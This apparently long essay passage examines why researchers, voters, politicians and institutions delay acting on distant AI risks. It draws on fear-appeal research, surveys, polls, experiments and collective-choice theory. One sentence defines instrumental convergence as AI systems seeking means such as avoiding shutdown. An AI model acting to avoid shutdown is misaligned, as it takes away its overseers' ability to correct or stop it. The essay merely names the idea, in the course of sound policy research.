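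Witte explains the role of efficacy as a sequence. People first ask whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it. If they believe they can, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the message. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals increased these defensive reactions (a correlation of 0.20) slightly more than they changed attitudes or behaviour.

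The reviews disagree about whether frightening people who don't believe they can act effectively is useless or just less effective. *Threatening communication* tests this more directly, but it covers only six studies. On either view, a safety campaign aimed at AI engineers should give them something to do that they expect to work. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better for actions people take once than for those they have to repeat. Signing an open letter is a single action, like getting vaccinated, so fear may do more to prompt it than to sustain a career in safety research, which takes years of effort.

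### What AI researchers think

If safety work depended on apprehension, and apprehension on how near advanced AI seems, AI researchers' support for safety work should rise as their expected dates get closer. Three surveys led by Katja Grace allow a rough check. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had rose from just under half to 69%, but the date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date fell to 2047, while support stayed at about 70%.

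Support therefore rose while forecast dates stayed the same, but did not change when they moved 13 years closer. The surveys did not follow the same people, and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences, so individual researchers who shortened their forecasts might still have become more supportive. The question also defined safety research broadly enough to include work on the flaws of present-day systems. Still, these results give no sign that nearer dates make researchers more supportive.

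Familiarity with the arguments may matter more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may have made people concerned, or people who were already concerned may have sought them out. The sample was small, and experts interested in the subject were probably more willing to answer.

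Many more researchers support safety research than do it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety research made up about 2% of all AI research. Most researchers who want more of it work on something else, perhaps because jobs and grants are in other fields or because they want someone else to do it. Making them more afraid would not create more jobs in safety research.

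### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told a conference that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison became a standard way to dismiss long-term safety work. It implies both that the problem is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, since people would have to settle Mars before they could know what crowding there was like.

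Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that Ng had ignored lead time. If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to respond. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison used the wrong problem, and that a better one would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were spending billions to build advanced AI, so the danger would come from a project already under way.

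Russell's answer about timing is sound, but it does not show that early work on AI would help. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks people should not worry too much about superintelligence until researchers have at least some idea how to build a machine cleverer than a cat. Engineers can deflect an asteroid because they know what asteroids are, but researchers do not yet have comparable knowledge of superintelligence.

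Some early work proved useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. They hoped that such methods would help people control more capable systems. Companies later used a version of the technique to make language models follow instructions. It also made those models much easier to sell, which may have hastened the development of the systems that safety researchers worried about. Ng was wrong if he meant that nobody could do relevant work in 2015, but it would have been hard then to tell which work would matter.

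### Starting decades early

Russell's example shows that people can work on safety without feeling that the danger is close. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. When he founded a research centre on the subject in 2016, he thought superintelligent AI would probably come within his children's lifetimes, which could mean eighty years. His main reason was a flaw in how researchers designed AI, which mattered regardless of when superintelligent AI arrived. If people give a machine a fixed objective and get it slightly wrong, a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it.

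Funders also moved early. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky made AI risk a priority at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), because he saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within twenty years. That estimate left a much later date quite possible. He argued that the problem was large, that few others were funding work on it, and that money could help, which is a funder's version of efficacy.

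These are public explanations, and people tend to report their reasons more readily than their fears. Others were openly alarmed, including Elon Musk, who called AI the biggest existential threat to humanity in 2014 and gave $10 million for safety research a few months later. So apprehension can lead to safety work, but some people have done it for other reasons. We can't infer from these pioneers how most engineers would behave, because the first people to enter a field are unusual almost by definition.

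The field may have grown partly because the work became more concrete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described problems that machine-learning researchers could study straight away, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it not to. Someone with no fear of superintelligence could work on that and publish the result. Many other things changed in those years, including funding, so the paper's contribution is hard to isolate.

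### When fear gets in the way

Weber wants people to feel more alarm about climate change, but she warns that they may have a limited capacity for worry. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risks had not changed. By analogy, an AI company's managers might worry less about loss of control after a frightening report on cyberattacks.

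Later tests have given this idea little support. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that their concern about climate change had barely fallen. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* describes a revolution in the theory and discusses whether attention, rather than worry, is what is limited. The difference matters little for an institution, because a board that spends its whole meeting on cyberattacks has no time left to discuss loss of control over AI, however worried its members are.

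Weber also describes a single action bias, in which people take one precaution, feel better and stop. American farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one. In another study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. Some of this may be sensible, since a farmer who can store grain has less need of insurance. But a company's leaders could set up a safety team, feel they had dealt with the risk and then give the team too little computing power to do its job.

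Fear can also make people avoid bad news. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down more on smoking but were less willing to have a chest X-ray. An AI company whose leaders are frightened might similarly accept new limits on a model while putting off the tests that could show how dangerous it is.

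People who avoid a subject can seem not to care about it. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman distinguishes apathy about global warming from denial, and thinks that people in denial feel more alarm than they can easily bear. If so, alarming them further would make things worse. An AI executive who dismisses talk of catastrophe could be in either state, and few of the people trying to persuade him would know which.

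Fatalism is a more open response. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive. He urged his readers to keep working anyway and to measure success by how much they improved the odds. This can preserve a sense of efficacy in people who have lost hope of winning, but it may not work for those with other careers open to them.

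Fear of a rival can turn safety concerns into a race. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and it became one of the companies leading the race. Ambition surely played a part too. Such races can outlast the fear that began them. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not have one, but nearly everyone else stayed.

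### The cost of a false alarm

People who expect advanced AI soon have to decide what to do in case they are wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) that he had so far favoured "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. They included independent testing of AI models, government monitoring of the economy and better security at AI companies. But he worried that powerful systems might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, in which case these measures would almost certainly fall short.

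The stronger measures he considered would do harm if the short forecasts were wrong. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a laboratory's staff and slow its work, and companies might later abandon it and end up less careful. Compulsory testing before release could provoke a similar backlash. Advocates might also dramatise particular misuses of AI to get politicians' attention, but if the misuse never came they would look alarmist, and people would be slower to listen the next time. A vivid demonstration could also give someone the idea of trying the misuse.

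Clark's "no regret" list is also open to question. It includes investment in chip factories and power stations, which his company needs. Someone more worried than Clark might regret that investment a great deal, because it could bring dangerous systems sooner.

The more likely a forecaster said a catastrophe was, the more credibility they should lose if it doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year, a sceptic puts it at zero, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. On the forecaster's view, there was a 73% chance of three years passing without a catastrophe, so if they do, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 42%. If the forecaster had said that a catastrophe was 90% likely within three years, it should fall to 9%. But listeners often remember only the date of a forecast.

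Evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher for each standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated for hurricanes. Those residents could usually see why a hurricane had missed them. People might be less forgiving of a warning about an AI catastrophe if they saw no sign that it had been close.

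AI has already had something like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Clark was then policy director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Other researchers mocked the decision, and the company released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives still signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, though the ridicule may have made some people more reluctant to speak up before then.

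Jonas thought it unfair to mock people whose warnings do not come true, because they warn in order to prevent the harm. If a government acts on a forecast and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the action may have worked. Forecasters can reduce this ambiguity by stating their conditions beforehand. Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave 2027 as their date "barring a substantial deliberate slowdown", so such a slowdown would not count against their forecast.

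## How voters and politicians weigh the long term

In a democracy, a law to license AI developers needs the support of legislators, who need the support of voters. Many political scientists think this dependence on voters makes governments short-sighted, because voters dislike making sacrifices now for later benefits and politicians expect to lose votes by asking them to do so. Experiments only partly support this view. Voters prefer earlier benefits but will wait for larger ones, and in a large Canadian study most local politicians chose a disruptive long-term project over a quick repair. With AI, the main difficulty may be that voters who support safeguards rarely base their vote on the issue.

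### Why voters discount later benefits

*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) tested whether the timing of a policy's benefits affects public support for it. Americans preferred a reform that would take effect within five years to one that would take 40, according to Barnfield's *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (2024). But Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience was the reason. Much of the preference came from doubt that the policy would produce its benefits and that later politicians would keep it going.

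Voters who doubt that a policy will last can look impatient. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 3% chance each year that a new government will scrap an AI safeguard. Even if she cares about 2046 as much as about today, a benefit 20 years away is worth 54% as much to her as a certain one, which is close to the effect of a 3% discount rate. If her estimate is reasonable, she is not biased towards the present. The White House's 2023 rules on discounting did not last long, which suggests that it may be reasonable.

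Doubts about whether a policy will work and whether it will last are stronger for AI than for most policies. Nobody has shown that a particular licensing law would keep a future system under human control, and a law passed today might have to survive several changes of government before such a system exists. If these doubts are the main obstacle, campaigners would gain more by persuading voters that a safeguard would work and last than by making the danger seem closer.

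In a Finnish experiment, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) found that participants only slightly preferred policies with benefits within two years to policies with benefits after 20 to 30 years. The study used a conjoint design, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. If Jacobs and Matthews are right, people who distrust politicians should have been especially wary of distant promises, but trust made no difference. This result weakens their explanation but does not refute it, because general trust in politicians is a crude measure of whether someone believes a particular promise.

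Barnfield tested longer delays on 2,405 people in Britain. Each participant made eight choices between life-saving policies that differed in cost, subject, number of lives saved (from 500 to 100,000) and how long the benefits would take to arrive. Participants aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy when the delay was 50 years instead of 10, and 32 points less likely when it was 100 years.

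Barnfield found no sharp drop in support for policies once their benefits fell outside a person's own lifetime. Such a drop would be expected if people discounted distant benefits because they expect to be dead by then. Among people aged 20 to 34, extending the delay from 50 to 65 years, roughly when they would expect to die, reduced a policy's chances by 4 points. Extending it from 65 to 100 years reduced them by 12. Both losses were about a third of a point per extra year. Parents discounted the future about as much as people without children, and people on the left about as much as people on the right.

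Participants cared much more about the number of lives saved than about the delay. They were far more supportive of policies that would save 100,000 lives in the distant future than of policies that would save 500 within their own lifetimes. Someone who discounted lives at 7% a year would prefer to save the 500 if the benefits were 90 years apart, because the 100,000 later lives would count for only about 227. On this evidence, most people would support protection against a distant AI catastrophe if they believed it would save a great many lives.

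In Barnfield's experiment, participants gave up nothing by choosing the later benefit, and the survey told them how many lives each policy was expected to save. Voters, by contrast, hear competing claims about whether an AI safeguard would save anyone. Barnfield suspects that uncertainty explains the remaining preference for earlier benefits, as Jacobs and Matthews found, but his experiment did not test this.

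### Relief wins votes and preparation does not

People's votes seem less far-sighted than their answers to surveys. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. This gives politicians a reason to spend too little on preparedness.

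The voters Healy and Malhotra studied may have been inattentive rather than impatient. People see relief arrive as cheques and supplies soon after a flood, but they have nothing to notice when a flood wall holds. Someone who would choose preparedness in a conjoint experiment may never learn that the government paid for any. Healy and Malhotra's evidence about causes is also weaker than an experiment's, because the spending they studied was not randomly assigned. But they measured votes, which politicians care about more than survey answers.

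AI safeguards, like flood walls, tend to go unnoticed when they work. If government testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the public sees an ordinary product launch. A minister who pays compensation after AI has destroyed thousands of jobs would get much more attention. Natural disasters recur often enough for some voters to compare a town that prepared with one that did not, but voters may have no such comparison for a global AI catastrophe.

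### Are politicians less patient than voters?

Politicians could be short-sighted themselves, whatever voters want. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with members of the public by giving both groups the same decisions. In one task, participants chose between a community centre with a $10 million budget in six months and one with a larger budget in two years. The larger budget rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the first amount for which each person would wait.

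Politicians wanted an average of $14.31 million to wait and citizens wanted $14.63 million, according to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In Belgium the two groups had the same average. Canadian politicians wanted about $1 million less than Canadian citizens, and Israeli politicians wanted about $0.8 million more than Israeli citizens, but the study included too few politicians from each country to be sure of either gap.

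Both groups were very impatient by the standards of official cost-benefit analysis. Asking for $14.31 million in return for an 18-month delay implies a discount rate of about 27% a year. But people usually discount short delays more steeply than long ones, so politicians probably would not apply 27% to a harm in 2040. The sums also rose in large steps, which exaggerates the rate, and some participants may have doubted that the later money would arrive. The averages also exclude the 30% of politicians and half of citizens who gave inconsistent answers.

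Some participants read a version of the task that mentioned an election. Politicians who read it wanted $14.65 million to wait, compared with $14.00 million for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Politicians with the least secure seats reacted less than colleagues in safer seats, although they should have reacted more if fear of defeat made politicians impatient. That difference was not significant either.

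Politicians differed more clearly from citizens in their reluctance to abandon a project. When a small-business loan programme had returned less money than promised, 84% of politicians voted to put in another $100 million, compared with 71% of citizens. This is a problem for the plan to start the cheap first stage of a safeguard early and drop the safeguard if the design fails, because the plan saves money only if politicians are willing to drop it.

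### The bridge experiment

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, ran a more realistic test of politicians' patience in a yearly survey of elected politicians in more than 400 Canadian local governments. They asked the politicians to imagine that a major bridge in their municipality was in very poor repair. Plan A was to patch it up, which would keep it open for another ten years. Plan B was to build a new bridge that would last at least 60 years, but construction would take five years and disrupt traffic throughout.

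The survey ran in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and produced 2,456 responses. A majority chose the new bridge every year. After the first year, the researchers made the short-term disruption it would cause more prominent, saying that residents would face a long detour, serious congestion and "considerable frustration". Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by about the same amount among the 629 politicians who answered both versions, so a change in who took part does not explain the drop.

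The higher costs may not account for the whole fall, because the researchers also made the repair more attractive. It took four months in the first version and ten weeks in the second, with little effect on traffic. The first survey was in 2020 and the others were later, so the pandemic or municipal finances could also have affected the answers. Still, the result fits the idea that politicians will accept disruption for a long-term benefit, but only up to a limit.

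In 2022 the surveyed politicians also rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether voters think about the short term or the long term when they vote. Of these politicians, 48% answered on the short-term side, 35% on the long-term side and 17% in the middle. Those who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge, a larger difference than the effect of the extra disruption.

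Sheffer and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs about voters, so their study does not show that convincing politicians that voters are patient would make those politicians plan further ahead. A politician who likes long-term projects may assume that voters like them too, or may say that voters are patient to justify a choice already made. The researchers acknowledge that other, related beliefs could explain the link between seeing voters as patient and planning ahead.

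They also suggest that politicians who see voters as patient pay less attention to short-term costs. The added disruption reduced support for the new bridge by 13 points among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted and by 8 points among those who thought the opposite. Only the 13-point fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

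Politicians who were about to face voters were not detectably more likely to choose the repair than those with years until their next election, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. This is possibly because Canadian local politicians usually win re-election and so may have little fear of losing. They may also believe that voters will put up with traffic for a better bridge. Or they may start to worry only in the last few weeks of a campaign, and measuring the time to an election in years could miss this. Politicians in closer contests might behave differently.

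The bridge is a favourable case for long-term thinking. Everyone knows what a bridge does, engineers can say how long one will last, and the new one would open in five years. The politicians also had to choose one plan or the other, because the old bridge needed work at once. A government can do nothing about advanced AI for years without any visible sign of decay. If politicians' support drops when a bridge causes more congestion, it could drop further for a safeguard with immediate costs and disputed benefits. Nobody has tested this by giving politicians a similar choice about AI.

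### What polls on AI regulation ask

Polls consistently find that most Americans want more regulation of AI. Some of these polls come from organisations that want it too. The Future of Life Institute, which published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), advocates regulation. Newspapers, universities and research centres have also asked about AI, as in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University survey described in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center instead asked how much AI mattered to people's votes.

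| Source | People polled | What they were choosing or rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | How AI development should proceed | 73% for slow, heavily regulated development |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% in favour, 23% against |
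| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, October 2026 | More government regulation or self-regulation by companies | Nearly 70% for more government regulation |
| WSHU, on the Quinnipiac poll | Voters, reported in October 2026 | A candidate who favours stricter guardrails or one who wants to press ahead | About 70% for the guardrails candidate |
| Pew Research Center | Registered voters, autumn 2026 | How important AI is to their vote | 44% "very important" |

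The majorities do not seem to depend on who sponsored the poll, since the newspaper's poll found similar results to those of the campaigning groups. Support also crosses party lines. In Georgia, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more.

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no rules for its AI systems, but only 38% would when the alternative had safety rules. People who choose mandatory standards over no regulation may likewise be rejecting an extreme option rather than endorsing a particular law. The institute's highest figure, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one left out how such a switch would work and who would pay for it.

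The questions in the table also include little about the downsides of regulation for the person answering. Canadian politicians supported the new bridge less when they read more about the detour, and voters might likewise support AI regulation less if it meant more expensive AI services or slower medical research. Barnfield's participants also preferred cheaper policies, although cost mattered less to them than the number of lives saved. A more demanding poll would describe one law, including its price and starting date, and have respondents compare it with another use of the same money.

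### What officials think

Local American officials want AI regulation about as much as the public does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,028 survey responses from elected officials in counties, towns and cities, about half from 2022 and half from 2023. Between the two surveys, the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

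ChatGPT came out between the surveys, so officials may have responded to a system they could try themselves, though other events that year could also have changed their minds. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

When Hatz and colleagues asked local officials how likely it was that their local government would have to make decisions about AI "in the next few years", 57% thought it unlikely. More than half did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions. Officials who expect no decisions about AI have little reason to learn about it, and so may be unprepared if they have to make one.

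Some local governments did face such decisions within a few years. In November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests over data centre measures, and the side opposing development won 40 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But the United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so most of the 57% may have been right about their own governments. Some may have seen data centres as a planning matter rather than a decision about AI.

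The 57% figure does not show that officials think AI's dangers are far away. A county commissioner could expect a catastrophe in 2028 and still think that only Congress could prevent it. National legislators have much more power over AI developers than local officials do, but a survey of local officials cannot show how soon those legislators expect to use it.

### Misjudged voters or low priority

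Politicians who fail to regulate AI may be underestimating how much voters want regulation. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that American politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. The Canadian politicians may also have underestimated voters. Nearly half thought voters were short-sighted, but Barnfield found that people would wait a long time for a large benefit.

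A politician who studied Healy and Malhotra's election results would have good reason to think that voters neglect the long term. Voters can be patient when a survey describes future benefits and still fail to reward a politician who provides them. Hatz and colleagues did not ask officials what their constituents thought about AI, so their survey cannot show whether officials misjudge their constituents' views.

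There is better evidence that voters rank AI low. AI came eleventh on Pew Research Center's list of 16 issues; 44% of registered voters called it very important, compared with 84% for the economy. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Mills reports that, after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI had driven 1% of people's votes, the lowest share of any option.

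The gap between 44% and 1% comes mostly from differences in the questions. Pew let people call any number of issues very important, while Buchanan's figure is for what drove their vote. The Quinnipiac question made it even easier to choose based on AI, because it described two candidates who differed only on that issue. Real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, so a voter who wants strict AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them.

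Voters can rank AI low without being biased or indifferent. If both candidates say much the same about AI, voters have good reason to choose between them on other issues. Voters may also expect AI to affect them mainly through jobs and electricity bills, and count those as economic concerns. Even 1% of voters could decide a close race if most of them leaned the same way.

A belief that advanced AI is far off also does not seem to be the main reason for its low ranking. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% of adults expected AI with expert-level abilities within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The pollsters first described these systems to participants, which may have made the systems seem more plausible. But if around half the public already expects them soon, persuading the rest may not move AI far up the list. Menon and Zhang's experiment is consistent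 with this, since earlier dates generally did not increase support for policies on job loss.

Voters do act on AI when they can vote on a nearby part of it, such as a data centre. Local ballot measures let them oppose a data centre without also choosing a party or a tax policy. Their main objections concern electricity, water, noise and the environment, and they can expect to notice these effects soon after a data centre opens. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while only 8% like them. The ballot results probably overstate national opposition, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

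Politicians therefore have a much stronger incentive to oppose a local data centre than to build an inspectorate for advanced AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told Newsweek's webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing AI was doing. A politician can respond to that feeling by blocking a data centre, which might slow AI development slightly but would not help a government test the most capable models or keep them under human control.

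## How groups turn members' views into action or delay

An institution may delay acting on a distant harm even if every member pictures the harm clearly and gives the future reasonable weight. Its response also depends on how it combines its members' views, who sets its agenda, when its money arrives and what its rivals are doing. For example, if all nine members of a legislative committee rank AI as the third most important issue before them, and the committee has time for only two bills this year, AI gets no bill, although no member considers it unimportant.

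### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

A group can keep abandoning its plans even if none of its members has present bias. The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011) explain why in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. A board might have two members who each discount the future at a constant rate. One gives a benefit next year 0.5 of the weight of the same benefit now, and the other gives it 0.9. For a benefit in two years, their weights are 0.25 and 0.81. If the board averages these weights, a benefit counts as 1 now, 0.7 next year and 0.53 the year after.

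If the board can have a benefit of 10 now or 14 next year, it takes the 10, because the 14 is worth only 9.8 to it now. If both benefits are a year further away, it prefers to wait for the 14, which is now worth 7.42, while the 10 is worth 7. So the board plans to wait for the larger benefit, then changes its mind a year later. Neither member changes their mind, because the impatient one prefers the 10 in both cases and the patient one prefers the 14.

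The board changes its mind because the impatient member hardly cares about later years and so has little influence over plans for them. That member accounts for half of the board's weight on the present, 36% on next year and about 0.3% on the tenth year. A commitment device would make the board keep to its plan, but only by overruling the impatient member, who never wanted to wait. For one person with present bias, the same device would protect a plan she made herself.

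These weights are extreme. With more ordinary ones, the board might rarely reverse a plan for next year but still break its long-range promises. Suppose one member discounts at 3%, the current British rate, and the other at 27%, roughly the rate implied by politicians' answers about the community centre. The safeguard costs 10 and brings a benefit of 18 ten years after they act. Today the board values that benefit at 7.5, so it refuses, and it would also refuse to schedule the safeguard for next year. But it would promise to start in ten years, because it now values the cost at that date at 4.2 and the benefit that would follow at 5.1. After ten years it would compare a benefit of 7.5 with a cost of 10 and refuse again.

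### When the result holds

Other ways of combining members' preferences, besides averaging, can also make a group inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv assume that each member discounts at a constant rate, that these rates differ, that the group ranks streams of benefits over several years by a single, smooth measure of value, and that it never goes against a unanimous preference. They prove that such a group can be consistent over time only if it follows one member's preferences alone. If members differ only in their discount rates, and the group adds up their valuations, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias.

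An obvious remedy, for the group to adopt a compromise discount rate and stick to it, can go wrong. The table shows how, using numbers added to one of Jackson and Yariv's examples. Each member values each of three programmes by adding up its discounted benefits.

| Programme | Benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | Ann, who counts only year 1 | Ben, who halves the weight each year | Cal, who counts all years equally |
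|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose Ann and Cal form a committee and agree to halve the weight each year, which is midway between their views. Under this rule, the committee chooses Steady over Late, although both members prefer Late.

Majority voting causes a different problem because the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. If Ben joins them, a majority prefers Late to Steady, Early to Late, and Steady to Early. When a chair puts two programmes to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore choose the outcome by setting the order, without changing anyone's opinion.

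Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), in which 60 people in Los Angeles chose payments for groups of three. The researchers imitated discounting by making later payments worth less to some recipients than to others. In one choice, the early option gave the three recipients 105, 105 and 80 experimental cents, and the late option gave them 32, 144 and 80. In another, both options came one period later, so the early one was worth 21, 95 and 80 and the late one 6, 130 and 80. Someone who wanted the largest total would pick the early option in the first choice (290 against 256) and the late one in the second (216 against 196), a reversal that counts as present bias. Across three such pairs of choices, 75% of participants showed present bias and only one person was consistent.

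Participants in this experiment didn't have to wait for the money, so their own impatience can't explain the result. The experiment supports the theory about adding up other people's interests. It is weaker evidence about what a cabinet does after an argument, because each participant decided alone and didn't have to persuade anyone.

Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can give weight to more than one member's views and still be consistent if the members' influence changes over time. On the first board, the patient member's share of influence would have to grow from 50% to 64% after a year. The board would then value the 14 at 10.6 and keep to its plan. After ten years, the patient member would have 99.7% of the influence. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also finds that consistency is possible when an assumption behind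 Jackson and Yariv's result is relaxed.

Millner and Heal defend the fairness of such a shift with a story about twins who inherit a fortune and split it equally. Ada spends her half quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who again gave the twins equal weight would want to divide Bertha's savings between them. In a family or a partnership, holding people to the original division seems reasonable. A legislature is different, because each election brings in members who never agreed to the plan but still get a full vote. Millner and Heal accept that fixed weights may be more realistic for decisions that pass between generations, which would include decisions about a safeguard that takes decades.

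Turnover can cause problems even when one person decides. According to *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), Harstad showed in 2020 that policymakers who are unsure of staying in office may discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. For example, a minister might strongly prefer money this year to money next year, when a rival could be spending it. She would care much less whether the money came in year nine or year ten, since she would probably be out of office by then.

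### Agendas, budgets and blame

Most proposals never get far enough for anyone to weigh their costs against their benefits. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments can deal with only a few issues at once, so they neglect a problem for years and then change policy abruptly. American federal budgets fit this pattern, because funding for most programmes changes little from year to year, while funding for a few changes enormously.

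A distant harm gets less attention because it has no deadline. If a farm subsidy expires in March, legislators have to deal with it before an AI bill that could wait until next year, when something else will be about to expire. Each year's decision may be defensible, even though the repeated delay looks like present bias to an outsider and can do as much damage. Making legislators more worried about AI would help only if it led them to put AI ahead of the issues that already fill their calendar.

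Annual budgets also cause delays. Since the mid-1970s, the US Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years. In other years it has usually passed a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at about the previous year's funding level and generally stops them from starting anything new. An AI inspectorate could therefore open six months late despite wide support, while an obsolete programme continued to receive money.

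When their money is about to expire, agencies also favour what they can buy quickly. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the budget year as in an average week, and that the computing projects they bought that week had lower quality ratings. An agency can order computers in a week, but training people to test advanced AI models takes years.

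Officials also think about who will blame them. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief and ignored preparedness. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Companies can easily blame a minister whose safety rule delays their products, but a minister who never adopts the rule will probably have retired if its absence leads to a catastrophe in 2040.

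Fear of blame can also make an institution too cautious, depending on what happens when it does nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Officials who approve a harmful drug may face public hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that earlier approval would have saved them. An AI licensing body would have a similar reason to hold back safe models. The legislature deciding whether to create that body has the opposite incentive, because companies can keep releasing models until it acts.

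In some governments, no one is responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. In 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI within their own fields instead of creating a new AI regulator. A financial regulator can deal with an unfair lending model, and a medical one with faulty diagnostic software, but losing control of a general-purpose system does not clearly belong to either. Each may assume that the other is dealing with it. They may also be right to stay out, since a regulator that exceeds its legal powers can lose in court. These officials may already be very concerned, but more concern would not give any of them the authority to act.

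### Companies and their rivals

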